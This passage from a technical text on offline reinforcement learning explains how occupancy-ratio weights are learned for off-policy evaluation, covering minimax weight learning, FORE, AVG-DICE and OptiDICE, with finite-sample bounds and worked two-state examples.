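The n^(−1/4) rate arises because the proof controls the value error through the squared error of the weights. Minimax weight learning has a more direct guarantee. Define the flow violation of weights ζ at a test function g as

Δ(ζ,g) = (1−γ) E[g(s₀,a₀)] − E_D[ζ(s,a)(g(s,a) − γg(s′,a′))].

At g = Q, the first term is ρ(π) and the second is the weighted average reward, so

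Δ(ζ,Q) = ρ(π) − E_D[ζ·r].

The value error is therefore a flow violation. If the critic's class F contains Q, the largest violation over F is at least as large as the value error.

To see what happens with finite data, suppose that the sample violation is within ε of the true violation for every ζ in the weight class W and every g in F. The true ratio violates nothing, so its largest sample violation is at most ε. The learned weights minimise the largest sample violation, so theirs is at most ε too, and their largest true violation is at most 2ε. Hence

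|ρ(π) − E_D[ζ·r]| ≤ 2ε.

No square root is necessary here, and the error is of order 1/√n. For finite classes, with probability at least 1−δ, ε is of order

C_W · C_F · √(log(|W||F|/δ)/n),

where C_W is the largest weight and C_F the largest absolute value of any critic. With rewards between 0 and 1, Q can be as large as 1/(1−γ), so C_F usually has to be that large as well. Uehara and colleagues prove a version for infinite classes, in which the logarithm gives way to the Rademacher complexity, a measure of how closely functions in a class can match random noise. The final average over recorded rewards adds an error of a similar kind.

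Doubling the weight bound or halving 1−γ therefore quadruples the data required, while squaring the number of candidate functions only about doubles it. None of these factors is exponential in the horizon. Uehara and colleagues point out that every unbiased estimator has exponential variance in the worst case, so some bias or some assumption about the functions is unavoidable.

These bounds are much too loose to serve as confidence intervals. Suppose there are a thousand candidate weight functions with values from 0 to 10 and a thousand critics with values from 0 to 2, with γ = 0.5 and 95% confidence. With 10,000 records, Hoeffding's inequality gives 2ε ≈ 1.8, which is uninformative because the value is already known to lie between 0 and 1. Reducing 2ε to 0.1 would take about three million records.

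If W does not contain the true ratio, the bound increases by the smallest worst-case violation that any weights in W achieve, so W only needs weights that nearly satisfy the flow equation for the functions in F. Because Δ is linear in g, Q need only be a weighted average of functions in F. If Q is some other linear combination of them, the bound grows with the sum of the absolute coefficients.

### Minimax Q-function learning

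The same paper exchanges the two roles. Minimax Q-function learning searches for a value function q and uses weight functions g as critics, minimising the largest absolute value of

E_D[g(s,a)(r + γq(s′,a′) − q(s,a))].

When g is the true ratio w, this is the average Bellman error of q under the target policy's occupancy, which exactly equals the error in the value computed from q. The critic's class must now contain w, or functions whose average is w. The statistical error has the same form, with the largest critic weight multiplied by 1/(1−γ). The final estimate averages q over starting states, so it does not require another average over recorded rewards.

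This formulation also gives another view of the double-sampling problem. If the critic can be any function with E_D[g²] ≤ 1, the largest squared violation equals the mean squared Bellman error, which cannot be estimated from single transitions when the state space is large. Uehara and colleagues attribute this difficulty to the size of the critic's class. A smaller class avoids the problem, and the value estimate remains valid as long as the class can represent w.

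### An accurate value from inaccurate functions

A small violation guarantees a good value estimate but says little about the learned function itself. Uehara, Imaizumi and colleagues (2021), in *Finite Sample Analysis of Minimax Offline Reinforcement Learning*, consider a critic class that contains only w, together with value functions of the form α₁Q + α₂. Many of these functions pass the test. In the two-state example, where Q = (0.5, 1, 2, 1.5), one of them is

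q = 2 − Q = (1.5, 1, 0, 0.5).

This function ranks the best pair, (B,stay), last. But every run starts with (A,move), so the function still gives the correct value, (1−γ) × 1 = 0.5.

Weights can be wrong in the same way. If Q is the only critic, a constant weight of 0.83 passes the test, as noted in the section on the shared Lagrangian. This does no harm if the analyst needs the policy's value under only one reward, but evaluating the policy under several rewards requires accurate weights. If the reward moves to (A,move), the constant weight gives an estimate of 0.08, while the true value is 0.5.

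To guarantee accurate weights, the critic's class must contain a function that exposes their errors. Since the true ratio has no violation, the violation of ζ can be written as

Δ(ζ,g) = E_D[(w − ζ)(g(s,a) − γg(s′,a′))].

If g(s,a) minus its expected discounted value at the next step equals w − ζ at every state-action pair, the violation is E_D[(w − ζ)²], the mean squared error of the weights. DualDICE's change of variables shows that such a g always exists. It is the discounted sum of the weight errors along the target policy's path. If all weights in the example are 1, the errors w − ζ are (−1, 4, 0, −1) and g is (1, 4, 0, 1). The violation at this g is 2, which equals the mean squared error, whereas the violation at Q is −0.1.

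This g depends on ζ, so the class must include a constant multiple of a suitable g for every candidate in W. Uehara and colleagues call this condition adjoint completeness. Under this condition, the squared weight error in the basic version of the method is at most a multiple of ε, so the weight error is of order n^(−1/4), the same rate as in DualDICE's theorem.

Ordinary completeness for weights uses a different test function, the flow residual. This is the right-hand side of the flow equation evaluated at ζ, divided by the data share, minus ζ. Using it as g makes the violation equal to its mean square. A small flow residual does not always imply accurate weights. If the policy correction is at most C_A and the recorded next states have the same distribution as the recorded states, the root mean squared flow residual is at least (1 − γ√C_A) times the root mean squared weight error. In the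 two-state example C_A is 4, so this factor is zero and the inequality gives no bound on the weight error. With finitely many pairs that all occur in the data, a positive factor always exists, but it may be small.

### Realizability and completeness

Realizability means that a function class contains the true function. Completeness is a stronger requirement, because a Bellman operator must map every function in the class, including the wrong ones, to a function in the class. The class of multiples of Q, for example, is realizable but not complete. It contains the zero function, which the Bellman operator maps to the reward. In the two-state example, the reward is (0, 0, 1, 1), which is not a multiple of Q.

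Minimax weight learning needs both w and Q to be realizable to estimate the value accurately, but it does not need completeness. If the weight class contains neither w nor an adequate substitute, the estimate keeps a bias that more data cannot remove. If the critic's class does not contain Q, the weights may have zero loss against every function in that class and still be wrong.

Realizability of Q alone is generally not enough. Uehara and colleagues cite a result by Wang and colleagues in which the error then grows exponentially with the effective horizon 1/(1−γ). Fitted Q evaluation, the standard algorithm without weights, repeatedly fits a value function to the reward plus its previous prediction for the next state. Jiang and Xie describe a classic example in which it diverges even with infinite data, exact fits, and a one-dimensional class that contains Q. Completeness prevents this by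 ensuring that the class contains every function the algorithm tries to fit.

A critic therefore allows a second realizability assumption, about w, to replace completeness. Which assumption is more plausible depends on the problem, but realizability is easier to work towards, because enlarging a class never makes it less likely to contain the true function. Jiang and Xie point out that enlarging a class can destroy completeness, because the image of every new function must also be in the class. When the critic has a separate class, adding critics can only help with completeness, though it increases sampling error, while adding candidate weights makes completeness harder to satisfy.

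Some models satisfy completeness by construction. For value functions, it holds in the low-rank model if the features of the current pair are known and the class is linear in them. Uehara and colleagues give a corresponding model for weights, in which the probability of the preceding pair, given the next state, is linear in features of that next state. The ratio of starting states to recorded states must also be linear in these features, and the data must come from a stationary process. Neither condition involves the reward. But the weights in this example are linear functions of the state features multiplied by the policy correction, so the analyst must know the behaviour policy's action probabilities, a requirement DualDICE was designed to avoid.

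### Faster rates with a penalised critic

Uehara and colleagues improve on the n^(−1/4) rate for the weights by subtracting a penalty, which they call a stabiliser, from the critic's objective. The penalty is a multiple of the mean square of g(s,a) − γg(s′,a′). Estimating it from one sampled next state per transition does not bias the solution, because the best critic against the true weights is zero.

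The gain comes from the critic shrinking as the weights improve. Let e be the size of the error in the weights. Without the penalty, the critic can remain large when e is small, so sampling noise in the violation stays at about 1/√n. The violation that reveals the error is of order e², so noise can hide the error when e² is below 1/√n, which means e below n^(−1/4). With the penalty, the best critic is itself of size e, which reduces the noise to about e/√n. Noise can then hide the error only if e² is below e/√n, which means e below 1/√n. The proof makes this precise with localised complexity measures, which consider only functions close to the solution. The fast rate applies to the flow residual under ordinary completeness, and to the weights themselves under the adjoint condition.

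For richer classes, the rates depend on how many functions it takes to approximate every member of the class to within distance τ. Suppose the logarithm of this number grows like τ^(−β), where β is d/p for functions of d variables with p bounded derivatives. The table gives the order of the value error, up to logarithmic factors, for β = 1 and for simple classes, such as functions linear in a fixed set of features.

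| Assumptions | Penalty on critic | Simple classes | β = 1 | Functions that converge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w and Q realizable | no | n^(−1/2) | n^(−1/2) | not guaranteed |
| One of them realizable, with completeness | no | n^(−1/4) | n^(−1/4) | the realizable one |
| One of them realizable, with completeness | yes | n^(−1/2) | n^(−1/3) | the realizable one |
| Both realizable, both with completeness | yes | n^(−1/2), best constant | n^(−1/2), best constant | both |

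The last row also requires the doubly robust estimator described below and a bounded factor for converting residuals into errors. In the second and third rows, convergence means small flow or Bellman residuals under ordinary completeness.

High-dimensional problems are much harder. For β = 4, the general bound is n^(−1/4) for the first row and n^(−1/8) for the second and third. At the n^(−1/8) rate, halving the error would take 256 times as much data. Uehara and colleagues also derive rates for neural networks, but these apply to exact solutions of the saddle-point problem, which training may not find.

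The fast-rate theorem does not apply directly to GenDICE or DualDICE, because GenDICE penalises ν itself and DualDICE penalises the weights. The paper reports a rate of 1/√n for the policy value in earlier DICE work, but in DualDICE's theorem 1/√n is the rate of the squared error.

### Multiplying the two errors

The doubly robust estimate from the Lagrangian takes the value given by a learned function q and adds the average of q's Bellman errors, weighted by the learned weights ζ. Its error, as before, is the average product of the error in the weights and the Bellman error of q. If the weights and values in the two-state example are all 10% too low, each gives an estimate of 0.45 on its own, when the true value is 0.5. The doubly robust estimate is 0.45 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.495, which is only 1% too low. Similarly, if both errors shrink at order n^(−1/4) as the amount of data n grows, their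 product shrinks at order n^(−1/2).

To use this property with finite data, Uehara and colleagues split the records in half. They learn ζ and q on each half, apply them to the other half, and average the two results. The split prevents the functions from fitting chance patterns in the same records that produce the estimate. If η_w and η_q are the error rates of the weights and the value function, the error of the final estimate is at most

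√(2V·log(1/δ)/n) + terms of order η_w·η_q, (η_w + η_q)/√n and 1/n,

with high probability, where

V = E_D[w(s,a)²(r + γE[Q(s′,a′)|s′] − Q(s,a))²].

The main term contains only the true functions w and Q, as if they were known in advance. The bound that assumes only realizability instead contains the largest variance that any pair of candidate functions can produce and the logarithm of the class sizes.

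V is the semiparametric efficiency bound, which Kallus and Uehara derived in 2019. No regular estimator, roughly one whose behaviour is stable under small changes to the problem, can have a limiting variance, scaled by n, below V. An estimator that reaches this bound is called efficient. The earlier proof that estimators could reach it was asymptotic, so it did not rule out error terms that grow exponentially with the horizon. The 2021 theorem has only polynomial terms, but it requires realizability and completeness on both sides.

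The efficiency bound shows when having to learn the weights increases the error. In the original two-state example nothing is random, so V is zero and the error can shrink like 1/n. If *move* at A fails half the time, as in the section on DualDICE, V is 0.49, and 100 records give a standard error of about 0.07, compared with 0.033 if the true weights are known. Only about ten of the records show what happens after moving at A, and the estimate depends on the success rate in those ten. The true weights, 6.67 and 0.67, already reflect the true success rate, so an analyst who has them does not need to estimate it.

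The errors in the value function and the weights multiply, so a faster rate for one can make up for a slower rate for the other. Suppose neural networks learn smooth functions with p derivatives in d dimensions at the rate n^(−p/(2p+d)). If d = p for the value function, its error is of order n^(−1/3). If d = 4p for the weights, their error is of order n^(−1/6). The product is of order n^(−1/2), so the value estimate converges at the usual rate even though the weights converge slowly. Reaching the best constant as well requires the product to shrink slightly faster.

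In their 2019 paper, Uehara and colleagues prove that with finitely many state-action pairs, the simpler methods, minimax weight learning and minimax Q-function learning, already reach the efficiency bound if each pair has its own parameter and the data mix quickly. Both then give the same answer as estimating the transition probabilities and computing the policy's value from them. The older method of Liu and colleagues, which learns state ratios and multiplies them by known ratios of action probabilities, has a larger limiting variance. It adjusts for the value of each state but not for the value of the action taken there, so random actions add noise. Uehara and colleagues suggest it may still be preferable when data are scarce, because the known action probabilities leave less to learn.

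## Learning the weights without a critic

The methods in the previous section train a critic alongside the weights. Other methods don't use one. Some repeatedly apply the flow equation to the weights, and one fits the weights directly to trajectory ratios. In both cases, each step is a regression or an ordinary density-ratio fit.

### The adjoint Bellman operator

Take any weights ζ and treat ζ·d^D as if it were an occupancy measure. The right-hand side of the flow equation gives the visits that would follow from it, and dividing by the data share turns these visits back into weights:

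(B†ζ)(s′,a′) = [(1−γ) p₀(s′) π(a′|s′) + γ Σ_(s,a) ζ(s,a) d^D(s,a) T(s′|s,a) π(a′|s′)] / d^D(s′,a′)

The adjoint Bellman operator B† has only one fixed point, the occupancy ratio w, because ζ = B†ζ is the flow equation divided by the data distribution d^D. B† is well defined only if the data contain the target policy's starting state-action pairs and every pair the policy could move to from a recorded one.

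In the two-state example, every weight starts at 1. The pair (A,move) gets 0.5 from starting visits plus 0.5 × 0.4 from arrivals, which totals 0.7, and (B,stay) gets 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. Dividing by the data shares gives weights of (0, 7, 0.6, 0). Applying B† again gives (0, 5, 1, 0), which is the true ratio. Two rounds are enough here only because the target policy never returns to A. In general, each round multiplies the total absolute error in ζ·d^D by at most γ, by the argument that proved the flow equation has one solution.

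In a large state space the data are too sparse to compute B†ζ pair by pair, but its average against any function g is easy to estimate:

E_D[(B†ζ)·g] = (1−γ) E[g(s₀,a₀)] + γ E_D[ζ(s,a) g(s′,a′)].

The right side requires only averages over starting states and single transitions. To iterate B† in practice, a method has to turn these averages into a new weight function.

### FORC: squared-loss regression

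FORC, the algorithm behind the recursively clipped occupancy, does this by least squares. It works on tasks with a fixed number of steps and learns a state ratio ω_h for each step h. Given the ratio for the previous step, it chooses the next one to minimise the average over recorded transitions of

(ω_h(s′) − ω_(h−1)(s) · π(a|s)/π_D(a|s))².

The best prediction at s′ is the average of the second term over all transitions that arrive there. This average equals the target policy's probability of being in s′ at step h, divided by the share of records that arrive in s′. Suppose all runs start in A and the behaviour policy leaves A a quarter of the time. Records that arrive in B have a regression target of 1 × 4 = 4, and those that stay in A have a target of 0. Multiplying the fitted weight of 4 in B by B's share of the next states, 1/4, gives an occupancy of 1, which is correct because the target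 policy always moves.

Huang and colleagues explain why the regression must use weights rather than occupancies. The flow equation adds up the visits that arrive at a state, but a regression averages over them. In this example, using A's occupancy as the regression input would give B an "occupancy" of 4. FORC therefore estimates the density of the recorded next states separately, by maximum likelihood, and then multiplies the regression's output by it.

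Each regression uses the weights from the previous one, so the weight class must contain the best prediction for any weights the previous step might produce, not just the true ratio. This is a completeness assumption for B†, even though there is no critic. It holds by construction in the low-rank model. After one transition, every occupancy and the density of the recorded next states are linear in the known next-state features. The best prediction is therefore a ratio of two linear functions, and FORC searches over all bounded ratios of this form. The errors of successive steps then add up instead of multiplying.

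B† shrinks the total absolute error, but least squares finds the closest function by a different measure of distance. Without completeness, the fitted weights can therefore be further from the true weights than they were before the step. van der Laan and Kallus describe a regression version of their method that also requires completeness. According to *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026), Huang and Jiang later extended the regression approach to the gradients required for policy improvement.

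### AVG-DICE: averaging trajectory ratios

Che, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *AVG-DICE*, avoid the recursion altogether. Their data are K complete trajectories with n transitions in total and known action probabilities. Let W_t be the product of the policy corrections before step t. Their estimate of the state ratio is

ω(s) = (n/K)(1−γ) × the average of γ^t W_t over all recorded visits to s.

This works because summing γ^t W_t over the visits to s and dividing by K gives an unbiased estimate of the target policy's discounted number of visits to s. Multiplying by 1−γ gives an estimate of the policy's occupancy of s, and dividing that by the share of the data in s gives an estimate of the ratio.

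When there are too many states to compute a separate average for each, AVG-DICE fits a function of the state to the values γ^t W_t by least squares. One penalty keeps the parameters small, and another keeps the average weight close to one. The second penalty contains the square of an average, which Che and colleagues rewrite with a Fenchel conjugate. Training therefore still includes a maximisation, but over a single number instead of a function. The regression targets do not depend on earlier estimates, so the method needs no completeness assumption. With linear features, the updates converge to the same solution as a regression on the true ratio with the same penalties.

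The drawback is that this method reintroduces trajectory weights. If every state has its own parameter and there are no penalties, the weighted average of any function of the state equals the average of γ^t W_t times that function, which is ordinary step-by-step importance sampling. The estimate is therefore unbiased, but its variance is no smaller than that of importance sampling. If the one-step ratios u are independent, the second moment of γ^t W_t is (γ²E[u²])^t. Discounting prevents exponential growth only if E[u²] is below 1/γ², or about 1.11 for γ = 0.95, and E[u²] is 2 in the coin-flip example from the first section. A regression that pools similar states can average out some of this noise.

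AVG-DICE also needs the behaviour policy's action probabilities and the time step of each transition, neither of which DualDICE needs. Che and colleagues recommend retuning AVG-DICE whenever the discount factor changes, because it appears in every regression target.

### FORE: the class and the loss

Fitted occupancy-ratio evaluation (FORE) also iterates B†, but it replaces least squares with a fit in relative entropy. For weights that average to one, define

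D(ζ‖ζ′) = E_D[ζ log(ζ/ζ′)],

which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the data weighted by ζ and the data weighted by ζ′. FORE models the logarithm of the ratio. For each function h in a class H, the candidate weights are

ζ_h(s,a) = exp(h(s,a)) / E_D[exp(h)],

so they are always positive and average to one, without any added constraint.

Given the current weights ζ, the next ones should minimise D(B†ζ‖ζ_h). Expanding the logarithm leaves two terms that depend on h, namely log E_D[exp(h)] and −E_D[(B†ζ)·h]. The second is an average of B†ζ against a function, so the identity above applies with g = h. The loss is therefore

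log E_D[exp(h)] − (1−γ) E[h(s₀,a₀)] − γ E_D[ζ(s,a) h(s′,a′)].

The first term lowers h wherever there are data, while the last two raise it at starting pairs and at the successors of heavily weighted records. The next state appears only in a term that is linear in h, so there is no double-sampling problem. The loss is convex in h, and also in the coefficients when h is linear in its features.

Each round is a standard density-ratio problem of the kind KLIEP solves. FORE has no sample from d^π, so it uses the starting pairs and the reweighted successors instead, and it updates the weights after each fit.

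```
Inputs: transitions, starting states, target policy π,
        class H of log-ratios, number of rounds K

draw a′ from π(·|s′) and a₀ from π(·|s₀)
ζ ← 1 for every record

Repeat K times:
    find the h in H that minimises
        log(average of exp h(s,a))
        − (1−γ) × average of h(s₀,a₀)
        − γ × average of ζ(s,a) h(s′,a′) / average of ζ(s,a)
    ζ(s,a) ← exp h(s,a) / average of exp h

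Return ζ
```

If the actions are few enough to list, one can average h(s′,a′) over the target policy's actions instead of sampling one. With neural networks, practitioners commonly refresh ζ after a few gradient steps, before the fit has finished.

### Why the iteration converges

The proof has two steps, one for B† and one for the fit. Start with two sets of weights, ζ and ζ′. After applying B†, each weighted dataset is a mixture of the same starting distribution, with share 1−γ, and its own old distribution pushed one step forward, with share γ. Relative entropy is jointly convex, so the divergence between two mixtures is at most the weighted average of the divergences between their parts. The starting parts are identical and contribute nothing. Pushing two distributions through the same random transitions cannot make them easier to tell apart, which is the data-processing inequality. Together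 these facts give

D(B†ζ‖B†ζ′) ≤ γ D(ζ‖ζ′).

Since B† leaves w unchanged, setting ζ′ = w shows that each exact round multiplies D(ζ‖w) by at most γ. The same argument works for every f-divergence, but van der Laan and Kallus choose relative entropy because it is the only one for which the fit reduces to the simple loss above.

Now consider the fit. Let u = B†ζ be the exact image, ū = ζ_h the fitted weights, and v = ζ_g any other member of the class. If H is convex, h can move a little way towards g without leaving it. Since h is the minimiser, this move cannot lower the loss, and so

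E_D[ū(g − h)] ≥ E_D[u(g − h)].

Writing out the three divergences shows that the difference between these two sides is exactly D(u‖v) − D(u‖ū) − D(ū‖v). It follows that

D(ū‖v) ≤ D(u‖v) − D(u‖ū) ≤ D(u‖v).

This resembles Pythagoras' theorem, with divergences in place of squared lengths. If the class contains the true ratio, v can be w, and fitting never increases the divergence from the truth. One round of FORE then satisfies

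D(ū‖w) ≤ D(B†ζ‖w) ≤ γ D(ζ‖w).

The inequality holds even if the image B†ζ lies far outside the class. FORE therefore does not need completeness, because the contraction and the fit use the same measure of distance.

Suppose the class does not contain w, and let ε_KL be the smallest value of D(v‖w) over the class. Suppose also that every h in H stays within R of its average over the data. Each round then adds an error of at most e^(4R)·ε_KL, so with unlimited data the divergence settles at or below e^(4R)·ε_KL/(1−γ).

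### Three rounds by hand

The original two-state example violates the requirement that w be positive (see the section on coverage), because w is zero at (A,stay) and (B,move). Every candidate ζ_h is positive, so D(ζ_h‖w) is always infinite and the bounds above are vacuous. The exact iteration still found w in two rounds, so the problem lies in the proof and the log scale, not in B†.

The remedy is to keep only records of pairs that the target policy visits. In the example these are (A,move) and (B,stay), which make up one sixth and five sixths of what remains. To make the iteration less trivial, let *move* fail half the time, as in the section on DualDICE. The target policy then spends two thirds of its discounted time in A, and the true weights on the remaining data are 4 and 0.4. With a separate log-ratio for each pair, every fit is exact:

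| Round | Weight at (A,move) | Weight at (B,stay) | Estimated value | D(ζ‖w) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.533 |
| 1 | 3.25 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.033 |
| 2 | 3.81 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.0022 |
| 3 | 3.95 | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.0001 |
| True ratio | 4 | 0.4 | 0.33 | 0 |

The theory guarantees a reduction of at least half in each round, and the actual reduction is about sixteenfold. The relative entropy D also limits the error in the value. For rewards between 0 and 1, this error is at most √(D/2) by Pinsker's inequality. After the second round, the bound is 0.033 and the actual error is 0.031.

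### The error with finite data

With n recorded transitions and n independent starting pairs, the finite-sample theorem states that with probability at least 1−δ,

D(ζ_K‖w) ≤ C · { ((1+γ)/2)^K D(1‖w) + ε_KL/(1−γ) + log²(en)/(1−γ)² · (r_n² + log(1/δ)/n) }.

Here D is a slightly more general form of relative entropy, because the fitted weights average to one on the sample but only approximately to one under d^D.

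The first term is the error remaining from the initial weights. With 10,000 records, reducing it to order 1/n takes 33 rounds when γ = 0.5 and about 1,840 when γ = 0.99. All rounds can use the same records because the proof bounds the sampling error for every weight function in the class at once, including those produced by earlier rounds.

The second term depends only on how well the class approximates w. In a theory based on completeness, this term would instead contain the worst approximation error over the images of all candidates.

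The third term is the sampling error, where r_n measures the complexity of the class. If the log-ratios are linear in d features, r_n² is of order d·log(n)/n. For functions of d variables with s bounded derivatives, where s exceeds d/2, it is of order n^(−2s/(2s+d)). The error in the policy's value scales with the square root of the whole bound. Up to logarithmic factors, that is n^(−1/2) for linear classes and n^(−1/3) for smooth classes with s = d. The critic methods had the same rates when one function was realizable, completeness held and the critic was penalized.

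The bound on the value holds simultaneously for all bounded rewards, and also for costs and the probability of visiting a particular region.

### Is a realizable ratio enough?

van der Laan and Kallus present realizability of the ratio as a sufficient condition for offline evaluation without any completeness assumption. As a statement about approximation this is right, but the theorem has other conditions that do a lot of the work.

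Convexity of H is one of them, and realizability is not enough without it. Suppose γ = 0.9, *move* succeeds only one time in ten, and the data consist of 20% (A,move) and 80% (B,stay). The true weights are about 2.63 and 0.59. Let the class contain only the true ratio and a weight of 1 everywhere. Starting from 1, the exact image is (1.31, 0.92), which is much closer to 1 than to the true weights, so the fit returns 1 again in every round. FORE therefore estimates a value of 0.8, when the true value is 0.47. A convex class would also include the intermediate log-ratios, and the iteration could move through them. Linear classes and balls of smooth functions are convex, but neural networks of fixed size generally are not. The theorem gives no guarantee for a non-convex class of networks, even if it can represent w exactly and training finds the best fit in every round.

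Positivity is harder to check than the two-state example suggests. An analyst who knows the target policy can delete records of actions it never takes, but deleting the states it never reaches requires knowing which states it visits, which is part of what the analyst wants to find out. The ratio can approach zero in some places, as long as the share of data with a ratio below t shrinks at least as fast as a power of t. A deterministic policy in a continuous action space usually has no ratio, because the exact action it would choose almost never occurs in the data.

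The weights can be kept above zero if they need not describe the policy's real starting states. *Soft Fitted Q-Iteration without Bellman Completeness* (2025) considers a process that restarts from a reference distribution over state-action pairs. By the flow equation, the process's occupancy of each pair is at least 1−γ times that pair's probability under the reference distribution. If the reference distribution is the data distribution, the ratio of occupancy to data probability is therefore at least 1−γ. These weights do not estimate the policy's value directly, but they are suitable for weighting a regression.

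The bound R on the log-ratios is the condition that weakens the guarantee most. It forces all weights to lie between e^(−2R) and e^(2R). For the class to contain the true ratio, e^(2R) must be at least the largest true weight divided by the smallest. Very small weights therefore weaken the guarantee as much as very large ones, whereas small weights do not weaken the guarantees for DualDICE or minimax weight learning. In the example from the table, with weights of 4 and 0.4, R must be at least 1.92, and the factor e^(4R) on the approximation error is about 2,150.

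The constant C in the finite-sample theorem grows like (1 + e^(2R))^p for an unspecified power p. One step of the proof uses an exponent of 16, which would give a factor above 10^26 in the same two-pair example. A more careful proof could surely reduce this. As it stands, the theorem establishes how fast the error shrinks but can't be used to calculate how many records to collect. C also depends on how heavily the starting pairs and successors can concentrate on pairs that are rare in the data. If some starting pairs or successors are missing from the data altogether, the analyst has to use the coverage-stopped version of FORE.

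Even with these conditions, the result contrasts with what is possible for value functions. Foster and Krishnamurthy (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, show that good coverage and a class containing the right value functions are not enough for efficient learning. In their hard problems, the largest occupancy ratio is bounded, yet the number of samples any algorithm needs grows polynomially with the number of states, so learning is infeasible when the state space is very large. They trace part of the difficulty to "over-coverage", where the data include states that policies would not visit, which can mislead an algorithm that learns values.

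FORE does not contradict this result, because a bounded ratio need not belong to a known, simple class. If the analyst knows nothing about the ratio's form, the class needs one parameter per state-action pair, so the d in the linear rate is the number of pairs and the data requirement again grows with the size of the state space. FORE is efficient only when the analyst can describe the shift from the data to the target policy with few parameters or a smooth function. Van der Laan and Kallus acknowledge that with weak overlap or many dimensions, this may be harder than estimating the value function.

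### Stabilising fitted Q-evaluation

Fitted Q-evaluation, the standard algorithm for estimating values, can diverge even when its function class contains the true Q-function. Occupancy weights can also correct this problem. Van der Laan and Kallus (2025), in *Fitted Q-Evaluation without Bellman Completeness via Occupancy Weighting*, attribute it to the same kind of mismatch that affects squared-loss fits of the weights. The Bellman operator reduces errors measured under the target policy's occupancy, while the regression minimises errors under the data distribution.

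The two-state example diverges if γ = 0.9, all rewards are zero, and the data consist of 80% (A,move) and 20% (B,stay). Let the candidate functions be multiples θ of a feature that is 1 at (A,move) and 2 at (B,stay). This class contains the true value function, which is zero. Both pairs lead to (B,stay), so the regression target is 0.9 × 2θ everywhere. Most records are of (A,move), where the feature is only 1, so fitting them requires a large coefficient. Each round multiplies θ by 1.35, so an initial error of 1 grows to about 20 after ten rounds.

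Under the target policy, the two pairs have occupancies of 0.1 and 0.9, so the occupancy ratio is 0.125 at (A,move) and 4.5 at (B,stay). Weighting the regression by this ratio leaves its targets unchanged but changes the multiplier to 0.924. The error now shrinks to 0.46 after ten rounds.

The general argument uses the flow equation once more. Let d_β be an occupancy measure of the target policy with its own discount factor β, and let δ be the difference between two candidate value functions. After one Bellman update, the difference is γ times the average of δ at the next pair. The square of an average is at most the average of the squares. By the flow equation, d_β is at least β times its own push-forward, so the mean square of δ over the next pairs is at most 1/β times its mean square under d_β. The root mean squared difference therefore shrinks by a factor of

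γ/√β,

which is below 1 whenever β exceeds γ². Least squares onto a convex class under the same weights cannot increase the difference, so the factor survives the regression.

The natural choice β = γ gives a factor of √γ, or 0.949 for γ = 0.9. The final error is then at most 1/(1−√γ) ≈ 19.5 times the smallest error that any function in the class achieves. For linear classes, a sharper result reduces this multiple to 1/√(1−γ) ≈ 3.2. A β closer to 1 speeds up convergence, but it usually makes the weights more uneven because the policy has more steps in which to move away from the data.

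In practice the weights have to be estimated, which FORE can do. The bound multiplies the error in these estimates by a measure of how far Bellman updates fall outside the value class. Under completeness this measure is zero, so the weights no longer affect stability. If completeness fails but the class contains Q, the weight error has only a higher-order effect.

If the two classes contain Q and w, and the conditions of FORE's theorem hold, both estimated functions converge to the true functions, whereas minimax weight learning guarantees only an accurate value estimate. FORE's stronger guarantee requires a convex value class, which again excludes ordinary neural networks, and weights bounded above and away from zero. The analyst can also use both functions to compute the doubly robust estimate.

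## Choosing a policy by optimising regularised weights

The methods so far evaluate a given policy. Finding a good policy by estimating the value of every candidate is usually impractical, because there are far too many candidates and each has its own occupancy ratio. AlgaeDICE alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. *OptiDICE* (Lee, Jeon and colleagues, 2021) removes the policy from the optimisation by searching for the best occupancy measure and then deriving the policy from it.

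### From policies to occupancy measures

An occupancy measure d determines its own policy, because the chance of an action in a state is that action's share of the visits there:

π(a|s) = d(s,a) / Σ_a′ d(s,a′)

Searching over policies is therefore equivalent to searching over all the occupancy measures that some policy could produce. The flow equation for pairs contains π and has a single solution. Adding it up over the actions removes π and leaves one condition per state:

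Σ_a d(s,a) = (1−γ) p₀(s) + γ Σ_(s̄,ā) d(s̄,ā) T(s|s̄,ā)

Every non-negative d that meets this condition belongs to some policy. The two-state example has four unknown occupancies and two conditions, so two numbers remain free. These correspond to the chances of moving at A and at B.

OptiDICE chooses among these measures by solving

maximise Σ_(s,a) d(s,a) r(s,a) − α E_D[f(d(s,a)/d^D(s,a))]

subject to the flow condition and d ≥ 0. With α = 0 this is the standard linear program for an optimal policy. A positive α penalises the f-divergence between the policy's occupancy and the data, so the program prefers policies whose visits resemble the records. In policy evaluation a penalty on the weights leaves the answer unchanged because only one set of weights is feasible. Here many are feasible, and the penalty affects which one wins.

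### The closed form for the weights

Write w = d/d^D and give each state's condition a multiplier ν(s). The Lagrangian is

L(w,ν) = (1−γ) E[ν(s₀)] + E_D[w(s,a) e_ν(s,a) − α f(w(s,a))],

where e_ν(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[ν(s′)] − ν(s). Lee and colleagues call e_ν an advantage, since it compares the outcome of an action with the value ν assigns to the state. The function ν depends on the state alone, so the objective contains no action except the recorded ones.

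The original problem maximises over w first and then minimises over ν. If every state is reachable, a standard result on convex problems (Slater's condition) allows the order to be swapped. For a fixed ν, each pair can then be treated separately. The derivative with respect to w(s,a) is e_ν − αf′(w), and setting it to zero gives

w(s,a) = max(0, (f′)⁻¹(e_ν(s,a)/α)).

The larger the advantage, the larger the weight. Substituting this formula leaves a minimisation over ν alone,

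(1−γ) E[ν(s₀)] + α E_D[h(e_ν/α)], with h(x) = max over w ≥ 0 of (xw − f(w)),

which is convex in ν. Its derivative with respect to ν(s) is the amount by which the weights violate the flow condition at s. At the minimum all these derivatives are zero, so the weights describe a real policy.

For f(w) = ½(w−1)², which gives the χ²-divergence up to a factor, the formula becomes w = max(0, 1 + e_ν/α). In the two-state example the advantages are

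- (A,stay): −½ν(A)
- (A,move): ½ν(B) − ν(A)
- (B,stay): 1 − ½ν(B)
- (B,move): 1 + ½ν(A) − ν(B)

With α = 1, the minimum is at ν(A) = −0.63 and ν(B) = 2.79. The advantages are 0.32, 2.03, −0.39 and −2.11, and the weights are (1.32, 3.03, 0.61, 0). Multiplying the weights by the data shares gives occupancies of (0.39, 0.30, 0.30, 0). The resulting policy always stays at B, moves at A 43% of the time, and has a value of 0.303. The policy that logged the data has a value of 0.176 from the same start.

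### What α does

Solving the example for other penalty strengths gives the following results.

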